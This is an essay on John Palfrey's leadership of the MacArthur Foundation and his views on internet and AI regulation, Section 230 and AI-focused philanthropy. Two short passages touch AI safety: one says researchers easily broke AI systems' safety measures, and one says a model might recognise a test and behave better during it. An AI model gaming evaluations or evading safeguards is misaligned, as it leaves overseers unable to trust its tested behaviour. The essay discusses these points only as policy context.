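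MacArthur has made such investments since 1983. By the end of 2024, it had committed $390.5 million of the up to $500 million its board had authorised for them. Almost half was in loans, and the rest was in private equity and guarantees. In October 2026 the foundation raised the allocation to $750 million, which Palfrey described in *Philanthropies: Let's Give More, Ask Less* (2026) as a revolving, long-term pool. The $750 million is therefore a limit on how much can be invested at one time. It should not be added to the foundation's grants, because most of it should be repaid. Some of these investments count towards payout when the money goes out, but under the tax rules the foundation must add repayments to what it has to distribute later.

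A foundation can fund work on climate change while the rest of its endowment includes shares in oil companies. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan et al., 2026) criticises large donors for investing against their own missions in this way. MacArthur announced in 2022 that it would divest from fossil fuels, and by October 2026 it had put $250 million of its endowment, under 3 percent of its assets, into investments chosen for environmental benefit as well as profit. MacArthur invests largely through pooled funds that outside managers run, so it cannot simply sell the oil shares in them. Selling shares also passes them to another owner, and the company goes on drilling. The decision to divest made MacArthur's finances more consistent with its grants, but its effect on emissions is probably small.

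### How MacArthur makes grants

Palfrey says that 18 years of asking for money gave him sympathy for applicants. The clearest change has been that grantees can spend their grants more freely. General operating support, which an organisation can use for anything from rent to salaries, made up 28 percent of MacArthur's grants in 2022, according to Inside Philanthropy. Another 17 percent were flexible within a project. Together, the two kinds rose from 20 percent of grants in 2019 to 45 percent in 2022, though most grants were still for specified projects.

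MacArthur's project grants now cover more of an organisation's running costs. Since 2020 the foundation has allowed 29 percent for overhead, which its *Set it at Six* (2025) calls the true rate. A project with direct costs of $100,000 can bring in another $29,000 for accountants, computers and office space. If a funder pays less, the organisation has to find the difference elsewhere, so a large project grant can strain its finances.

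MacArthur has also let some recipients replace a written final report with a conversation, and made some operating grants without an application. It was working with other funders on a common form, because applicants keep re-entering about 40 percent of the same information. In his October 2026 appeal, Palfrey asked other foundations to "give more and ask less" of the organisations they fund. The drawback of asking less is that reports are one way a foundation finds out whether its grants work. Before he took the job, Palfrey told the Harvard Gazette in *Seeking solid return on philanthropy* (2019) that he was eager to learn what MacArthur knew about its impact.

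Recipients of MacArthur's operating support may spend the money as they like, but they need the foundation's continued approval to keep receiving it. Palfrey told Inside Philanthropy that MacArthur would not give such support indefinitely to an organisation that had failed to diversify or to act inclusively.

### The Big Bets and Press Forward

MacArthur calls a large programme aimed at one problem a Big Bet. Julia Stasch, Palfrey's predecessor, had closed many smaller programmes to concentrate money on a few of these, including climate change, the overuse of jails, nuclear risk and corruption in Nigeria. Her Big Bets had time limits, the last in 2026. Palfrey did not set these dates, but he had to manage the withdrawals, which worried people in the fields losing a major funder. He had a say in what came next, and by December 2026 the foundation listed climate, local news and AI as its three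 Big Bets.

The local news programme grew out of Press Forward, which MacArthur helped to launch in 2023. More than 20 funders pledged $500 million over five years to local journalism, and by October 2026 the network had 48 chapters. The pledge averages $100 million a year, enough to employ about 1,000 journalists at a total cost of $100,000 each. According to the Pew Research Center, American newspapers lost about 40,000 newsroom jobs between 2008 and 2020. In *Collective Action for the First Amendment* (2026), Palfrey argued that news organisations need "runway, not rescue", meaning several years of flexible money while they find other income. He does not expect philanthropy to restore the old industry.

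Associations representing more than 10,000 journalists and organisations of colour criticised the promise of "growth with equity and diversity of thought" in Press Forward's statement of values as too vague. "Diversity of thought" can describe a newsroom with a range of political opinions but hardly any Black reporters. Inside Philanthropy suggested that Palfrey's preference for working with many funders might make it harder to take a firm position on race, since some partners will want softer language.

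Foundation money also puts journalists in an awkward position with their funders. In 2024 MacArthur granted half a million dollars to Capital & Main, a California news organisation, which gave Palfrey an award two years later. He accepted it but said he had mixed feelings about foundation leaders receiving such honours. He has said that funders must protect editorial independence.

### Defending non-profits and the rule of law

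In 2025 Palfrey also became more outspoken about politics. In *Stepping Up Takes Many Forms* (2025), he reported that by August more than 700 foundations had signed a statement defending their freedom to choose what they fund, a freedom he based on the First Amendment. By then MacArthur had committed $60 million beyond its original budget to more than 60 organisations, including $1 million for a project offering legal help to non-profits in Illinois. It has also committed $100 million to protect democracy, covering voting rights, civil rights and the rule of law.

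The practical argument for a joint statement is that a government will find it harder to single out one foundation if hundreds of others have already promised to object. Without that promise, the others may keep quiet in the hope of escaping notice. Palfrey made the same point about journalists in September 2026, when the White House barred three news outlets from its press room and others took their side. In a speech in Boston, published as *Democracy: Our American Experiment* (2026), he urged foundations to choose "defiance over deference" and to speak more loudly for the groups they support.

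Critics on the left share Palfrey's dislike of deference but doubt that foundations should have so much power. Collins and colleagues argue that the holders of concentrated private wealth decide whether to act in the public interest while being "accountable to almost no one". They estimate that taxpayers subsidise up to 73 cents of each dollar that the richest Americans give to charity. On this view, a foundation's money is partly public, and the First Amendment is not enough to justify its trustees' freedom to direct it.

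Conservatives object more to what MacArthur funds. They see its support for voter mobilisation and the reparations movement as politics at the taxpayer's expense, though the law bars foundations from backing candidates. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised the tax on the investment income of the largest foundations, including MacArthur, from 1.39 to 10 percent. The Senate removed the increase.

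Palfrey has answered part of this by saying that foundations may have a point of view, that they should not take over services that voters have assigned to government, and that MacArthur should publish what it spends. Publishing the figures lets outsiders criticise MacArthur's choices but does not give them a vote on its board.

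## What Palfrey has argued about regulating the internet and AI

Palfrey now wants Congress to regulate AI, but when he began writing about the internet he hoped, like many of the people around him, that governments would leave much of it to its users. For example, *Why the Internet is Good*, a Berkman Center essay from 1999, when Palfrey was a student, urged governments to "tread lightly" because the network's own ways of settling problems had mostly worked.

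### Governance by users

In December 2003, some countries at a United Nations summit in Geneva called for an international government for the internet. In *The Accountable Internet*, Johnson, Crawford and Palfrey (2004) replied that users could do much of the governing themselves. They applied the idea to spam, spyware (software that secretly records what people do on their computers) and network security. Laws had done little to solve these problems because offenders could work from abroad. Microsoft was reporting that 83 percent of messages reaching its Hotmail accounts were spam.

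Email programs at the time accepted a message from anyone unless something looked wrong with it. Palfrey and his two co-authors wanted programs to accept a message only if they could verify the sender and the recipient had reason to trust that sender. A stranger could still get through on the recommendation of a mutual acquaintance. Internet providers would treat each other the same way and refuse traffic from networks that tolerated spammers. Senders could keep their pseudonyms, because the recipient only needed to know that a message came from the same sender as before.

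Palfrey and his co-authors argued that people need a state to protect them from violence, because a burglar can break down a door. But they thought people could often protect themselves from unwanted data, because nobody can force a message past a filter that rejects its sender. They concluded that even representative democracy was "not the best available form of governance" for the internet.

One objection is that most people never change their settings, so companies would end up making the rules. Johnson and colleagues answered that customers could leave a provider whose filters they disliked. They wrote that this would require that no provider have a monopoly, and might require providers to disclose what they blocked. They still saw a role for governments in fighting hacking and child abuse. In his *Submission to the Workshop on Internet Governance* (2004), Palfrey advised governments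 to defer to users wherever this could work and to treat central control as the second option.

Some of this came true, in that email providers now routinely verify which domain a message comes from. But few people keep an invitation-only inbox, and a handful of very large companies do most of the filtering. The threat to leave is weaker still on social networks, because users who leave lose touch with the people who stay.

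### The elections at ICANN

In *The End of the Experiment*, Palfrey (2004) examined an attempt to govern part of the internet by voting. ICANN, the Californian non-profit that manages domain names, was founded in 1998 under an agreement with the US government. In 2000 it let internet users around the world elect five of its nineteen directors, and more than 76,000 people registered to vote. It then changed its by-laws, and the elected directors' terms ended in December 2002.

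Palfrey thought the vote itself had gone fairly well, but ICANN's work was too technical to interest most users. Its structure was also too complicated for those who did take part to tell whether the board was listening. Thousands of people had commented on ICANN's plans, with little apparent effect on important decisions. Electing only some of the directors produced what he called a "semidemocracy", in which ICANN had the expense of elections but voters could not remove an interest group that captured the board.

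Palfrey wanted ICANN to stop trying to prove that the internet could govern itself and to concentrate on its technical job. It could become fully democratic, become openly undemocratic, or be replaced by an organisation set up by treaty. He thought such an organisation or some other conventional structure might well be best, though a treaty body could be bureaucratic and remote from users. He also admitted that the Berkman Center, which had studied representation for ICANN in 1999, could be accused of confusing the two aims itself.

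Someone who believes in user governance might still consider a treaty body for domain names. People can each keep their own list of trusted senders, but a domain name has to lead everyone to the same website, so somebody has to keep a single list. Governments did not replace ICANN, which is still a Californian non-profit. The United States gave up its oversight of the organization in 2016.

### A code for companies facing foreign censors

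By 2006 the OpenNet Initiative had shown that governments could control the internet well enough if private companies helped them. Yahoo had given the Chinese authorities information about a journalist who then went to prison. Microsoft's blogging service in China rejected titles containing the word "democracy". Some members of Congress wanted to outlaw such cooperation. According to The Nation's *Helping China's Censors*, their draft Global Online Freedom Act would have forbidden American companies to store user data in China and let people harmed by Yahoo's work with the police sue the company in American courts.

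Palfrey wanted the companies to act before governments did. In his February 2006 testimony, quoted in the Berkman Center's *The Internet in China*, he accepted that Congress might have to step in if the industry could not solve the problem, but he opposed banning American technology companies from China. In *Reluctant Gatekeepers*, a chapter he wrote later that year, he proposed a voluntary code and an institution to monitor it, which would include human rights groups and others with no financial stake. His model was the Sullivan Principles, a code for companies operating in South Africa under apartheid. States could turn the code into law once it was stable. He thought a statute written from scratch would be a blunt instrument and out of date by the time it passed.

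Palfrey and Zittrain (2007), in *Catalysts for corporate responsibility in cyberspace*, called the proposed act a "second resort" and suggested that the threat of legislation might work better than a law. They acknowledged that under self-regulation, companies would be policing themselves, a company that refused to sign the code could gain an advantage over those that did, and the signatories could weaken or abandon it at any time. For these reasons, they wanted the code to become law eventually.

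Palfrey later told Congress that it would be "premature to act now with blunt legislation", according to the OpenNet Initiative's *Palfrey Testifies on Complying with Foreign Censorship Laws*. He argued that if a law drove American companies out of China, local companies with less regard for privacy and free speech would replace them. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo did adopt a code in 2008, when they helped to found the Global Network Initiative with human rights groups, academics and investors. Congress has not made the code law, though that part of the plan was meant to fix the weaknesses of self-regulation.

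### The 2023 case for legislation

In November 2023 Palfrey gave priority to legislation in *Underregulating tech is a relic of the 90s*, an article for The Hill, a Washington newspaper. He argued from the premise that the United States had chosen not to regulate the internet in the 1990s for fear of stifling innovation and losing ground to other countries. This is broadly right, though Congress did pass laws on online copyright and children's privacy in 1998.

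He then argued that Section 230 had freed technology companies from accountability. The 1996 provision bars courts from treating a service as the publisher of what its users post, and lets a service remove posts in good faith without becoming liable for the rest. Congress was responding to a 1995 New York ruling that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post partly because it moderated its message boards. The ruling made services that moderated nothing seem safer from lawsuits. Section 230 removed that incentive not to moderate, but it also protects services that know about harmful posts and do nothing. It does not protect against federal criminal charges or copyright claims.

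The weakest step in Palfrey's argument is his claim that Section 230 made women, children and people of colour more vulnerable to harassment, revenge porn, voter suppression and eating disorders. Ending the immunity would not make lawful speech unlawful, and the First Amendment protects most posts that praise extreme dieting. Palfrey also complained that the Supreme Court had upheld the status quo in cases against Google and Twitter earlier that year, but the court avoided ruling on Section 230. It found that the plaintiffs, relatives of people killed in terrorist attacks, had no good claim against the companies.

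Matthew Herrick's case is a better example for Palfrey's side. Herrick's former boyfriend used fake profiles on Grindr, a dating app, to send hundreds of men to Herrick's home and workplace. Herrick said the company had ignored his repeated complaints. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected his lawsuit, largely because of Section 230.

Palfrey's last premise was that AI could make these harms worse. He cited researchers who had easily broken the safety measures on AI systems, and warned about hate speech and biased facial recognition. But the comparison with social networks is imperfect, because Section 230 covers what other people post, while a chatbot writes its own answers. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the two politicians who drafted Section 230, have said that it does not protect generative AI. If they are right, AI companies have been easier to sue from the beginning than social networks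 were. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and Palfrey also wanted companies to test new systems before releasing them.

Palfrey concluded that Congress should write into law the testing rules in President Biden's executive order on AI, support digital rights, and close "the most dangerous loophole" in Section 230, though he did not say what it was. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which supports Palfrey's case for putting the rules into law.

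### The case against

Defenders of Section 230 think that weakening it would mainly lead companies to delete more posts. A service may earn a fraction of a cent from a post and spend tens of thousands of dollars defending a lawsuit over it, so its safest course is to remove anything that draws a complaint, including true accusations against powerful people. Large companies can afford moderators and lawyers, but a small forum may have to close. In 2010 an Italian court convicted three Google employees over a video a user had posted. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2010), an American digital rights group, warned Congress that the legal theory behind the convictions might force companies to review everything users post. An Italian appeals court later overturned the convictions.

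A narrower reform could make a service liable only if it ignored a specific warning. That would help someone like Herrick, but anyone who wanted a post removed could send a warning too.

The other objection is that early rules slow innovation, because legislators do not yet know which harms will matter and small companies find compliance hardest to afford. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found some evidence for this in 2022, when they estimated that the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, drove about a third of the apps out of Google's store and halved the arrival of new ones. Some of those apps may have depended on misusing personal data, so the loss was not all bad. Waiting is also risky, because by the time the harms are clear the companies may be big enough to fight off any law. Palfrey noted that leading technology companies were asking for a new approach, but they may welcome rules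 that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

### Whether Palfrey changed his mind

Palfrey has been fairly consistent on Section 230. He argued for narrowing it in February 2009, while defending the child safety task force, and the 2023 article was a more forceful version of the same view. He was never against all regulation. The 2004 plan for user governance relied on governments to prevent monopolies, and he and Rogoyski later described net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, as sound public policy if done right.

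Palfrey wanted users to act first in 2004, companies in 2006, and Congress in 2023. The difference is partly due to the problems he was writing about. A law that drove American companies out of China might have left Chinese users worse off, but this worry does not apply to a law about harm to Americans. Still, in 2023 he blamed the hands-off approach on technology companies and their supporters without mentioning that he had once preferred user governance to democratic government for much of the internet. His view did change, and the change was reasonable, because his early plan needed competition and open disclosure, and the market for social networks provided little of either.

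### AI for public problems

Palfrey imagined a free public AI system in *Future Problem-Solving* (2025), an essay in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts & Sciences. The system would rank responses to climate change by their chance of success, cost, speed and effects on different communities, and show funders who was best placed to carry them out. It could also show how one problem affects another. More nuclear power, for example, might reduce emissions but increase the risk of accidents or conflict. The system would need large open datasets, but companies now keep much of the useful data to themselves.

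He conceded that nothing like this exists, that relying on a single system could be dangerous, and that governments would distrust a black box built by rich countries. Ranking the options requires deciding how much cheap electricity in one place is worth compared with flooded farmland in another, and more data will not settle that. Climate policies also fail because the people who would lose from them resist, even when everyone knows which policies would work.

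His smaller examples are more convincing. The Masakhane project uses AI to translate African languages, which could help people deal with governments that work only in English. The Philanthropy Data Commons, which MacArthur and other funders set up in 2021, links information about grants and proposals so that applicants have less paperwork and funders can find them more easily.

Palfrey's main complaint was that companies and a few powerful governments are shaping AI while civil society has too little say. Non-profits working in schools, hospitals and courts will have to deal with the results, but they lack the money and authority to influence them. He wanted foundations to fund that influence. He also wrote that the industry had not fulfilled its promises, dating back to the mid-1990s, to regulate itself. He had been much more hopeful in 2006. He was less careful about the state of the law,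 and months after Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, he listed it among the building blocks already in place.

The essay leaves out existential risk, the possibility that AI could end human life. Palfrey wrote that such questions were "worthy of attention" but well covered elsewhere. People who put this risk first would object that every benefit he describes depends on avoiding it. In their view, giving civil society a voice would not help much if nobody knew how to control a system more capable than its makers. They could add that a widely discussed subject can still lack money for technical work, which a foundation can provide.

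In his essay on philanthropy, Palfrey called nuclear weapons an existential threat that demanded more action, but he did not explain why AI should be different. He could fairly leave some subjects to others, given the essay's topic.

### The post of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of three of the largest AI companies seemed to agree that the industry should moderate its pace. The next day, in *Holding up more voices in this big week*, Palfrey (2026) called this good but not enough. He endorsed outside verification of alignment (whether AI systems pursue the aims people intend), guardrails on technical development, and international cooperation, perhaps including treaties, so that no country need fear a rival racing ahead and gaining a permanent advantage. He had observed earlier, in *Reluctant Gatekeepers*, that coordinated international action had rarely solved problems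 online.

These proposals directly concern the risk he had set aside a year earlier. He did not address the hard questions of who should do the verification and where the limits should be set. Outside testers would need deep access to a company's models and training methods, and they would have to account for the possibility that a model recognises a test and behaves better during it.

Palfrey doubted that the companies would do anything differently. He called their statements "just words" from businesses that had mostly charged ahead while governments set few meaningful limits. The weaknesses he and Zittrain had found in voluntary codes also apply here. A company that slows down may lose to one that does not, and any company can change its mind.

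He also asked who the world should listen to besides Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. His suggestions included the scholar Alondra Nelson, who led work on a proposed AI bill of rights under Biden, Martha Minow, and his old co-author Urs Gasser. He already had ties to all three, although the post was about hearing new voices: Nelson sits on MacArthur's board, and Minow was a trustee when it hired him. He also invited other names and received dozens.

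### From views to grants

Palfrey's wish to give more people a say has shaped MacArthur's grants more clearly than his other views on AI. In 2023 MacArthur and nine other philanthropies pledged more than $200 million for research, policy and advocacy on AI in the public interest.

MacArthur also has its own programme, described in the foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest*. The programme funds ways to evaluate and audit AI systems, work on laws and regulations, and networks of people trying to use AI responsibly in fields such as health care and education. This is the closest match to the outside verification that Palfrey supported in September, although the programme is mostly about AI's effects on people and communities. MacArthur chooses the recipients and does not accept unsolicited proposals. It has also committed to a Big Bet on AI, called AI Opportunity.

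The largest joint effort is Humanity AI, in which ten philanthropies have pledged $500 million over five years. MacArthur's partners are Ford, Mellon, Packard, Doris Duke, Lumina, Kapor, Mozilla, Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment. MacArthur's first contribution was $10 million. On the TechStuff podcast episode *You Didn't Get a Vote on AI's Future*, Palfrey and Michele Jawando, the head of Omidyar Network, presented the coalition as a way for everyone to shape the technology, though the public did not choose the ten funders.

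On 10 September, Humanity AI opened 2 percent of the pledged money to applicants through a $10 million call for projects on education, work and the economy, or the arts and humanities (Humanity AI, 2026). The people most affected by AI had to lead the projects. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) gives the example of workers challenging AI surveillance in their workplace. The lead applicant had to be an American charity, though individuals could apply through one. Grants ran from $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years. The call excluded projects that were only research or mainly taught people to use AI. Applicants could set their own goals within the subjects the funders had chosen.

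These sums are small compared with what the AI companies plan to give. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) reported that in October 2026 Anthropic promised 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund, which would be worth $100 billion if the company were valued at $2 trillion. OpenAI's foundation held a stake worth about $130 billion. Anthropic had already committed $200 million to AI's effects on jobs, about as much as the ten philanthropies had pledged for all their AI work in 2023.

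Shares are not grants, and their value could fall. But if Anthropic's fund reached $100 billion and spent 5 percent a year, it would give away $5 billion annually, compared with an average of $100 million from Humanity AI. The fund doesn't have to spend that much. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) explains that it will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, without the minimum payout and public tax returns that the law requires of a foundation.

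Humanity AI cannot compete on size, but it is better placed to pay for criticism of the AI companies. Its independence has limits, since Mozilla, one of its members, has long got most of its income from Google. Even so, a union that objects to an AI system at work would probably rather take money from Humanity AI than from the company that built the system.
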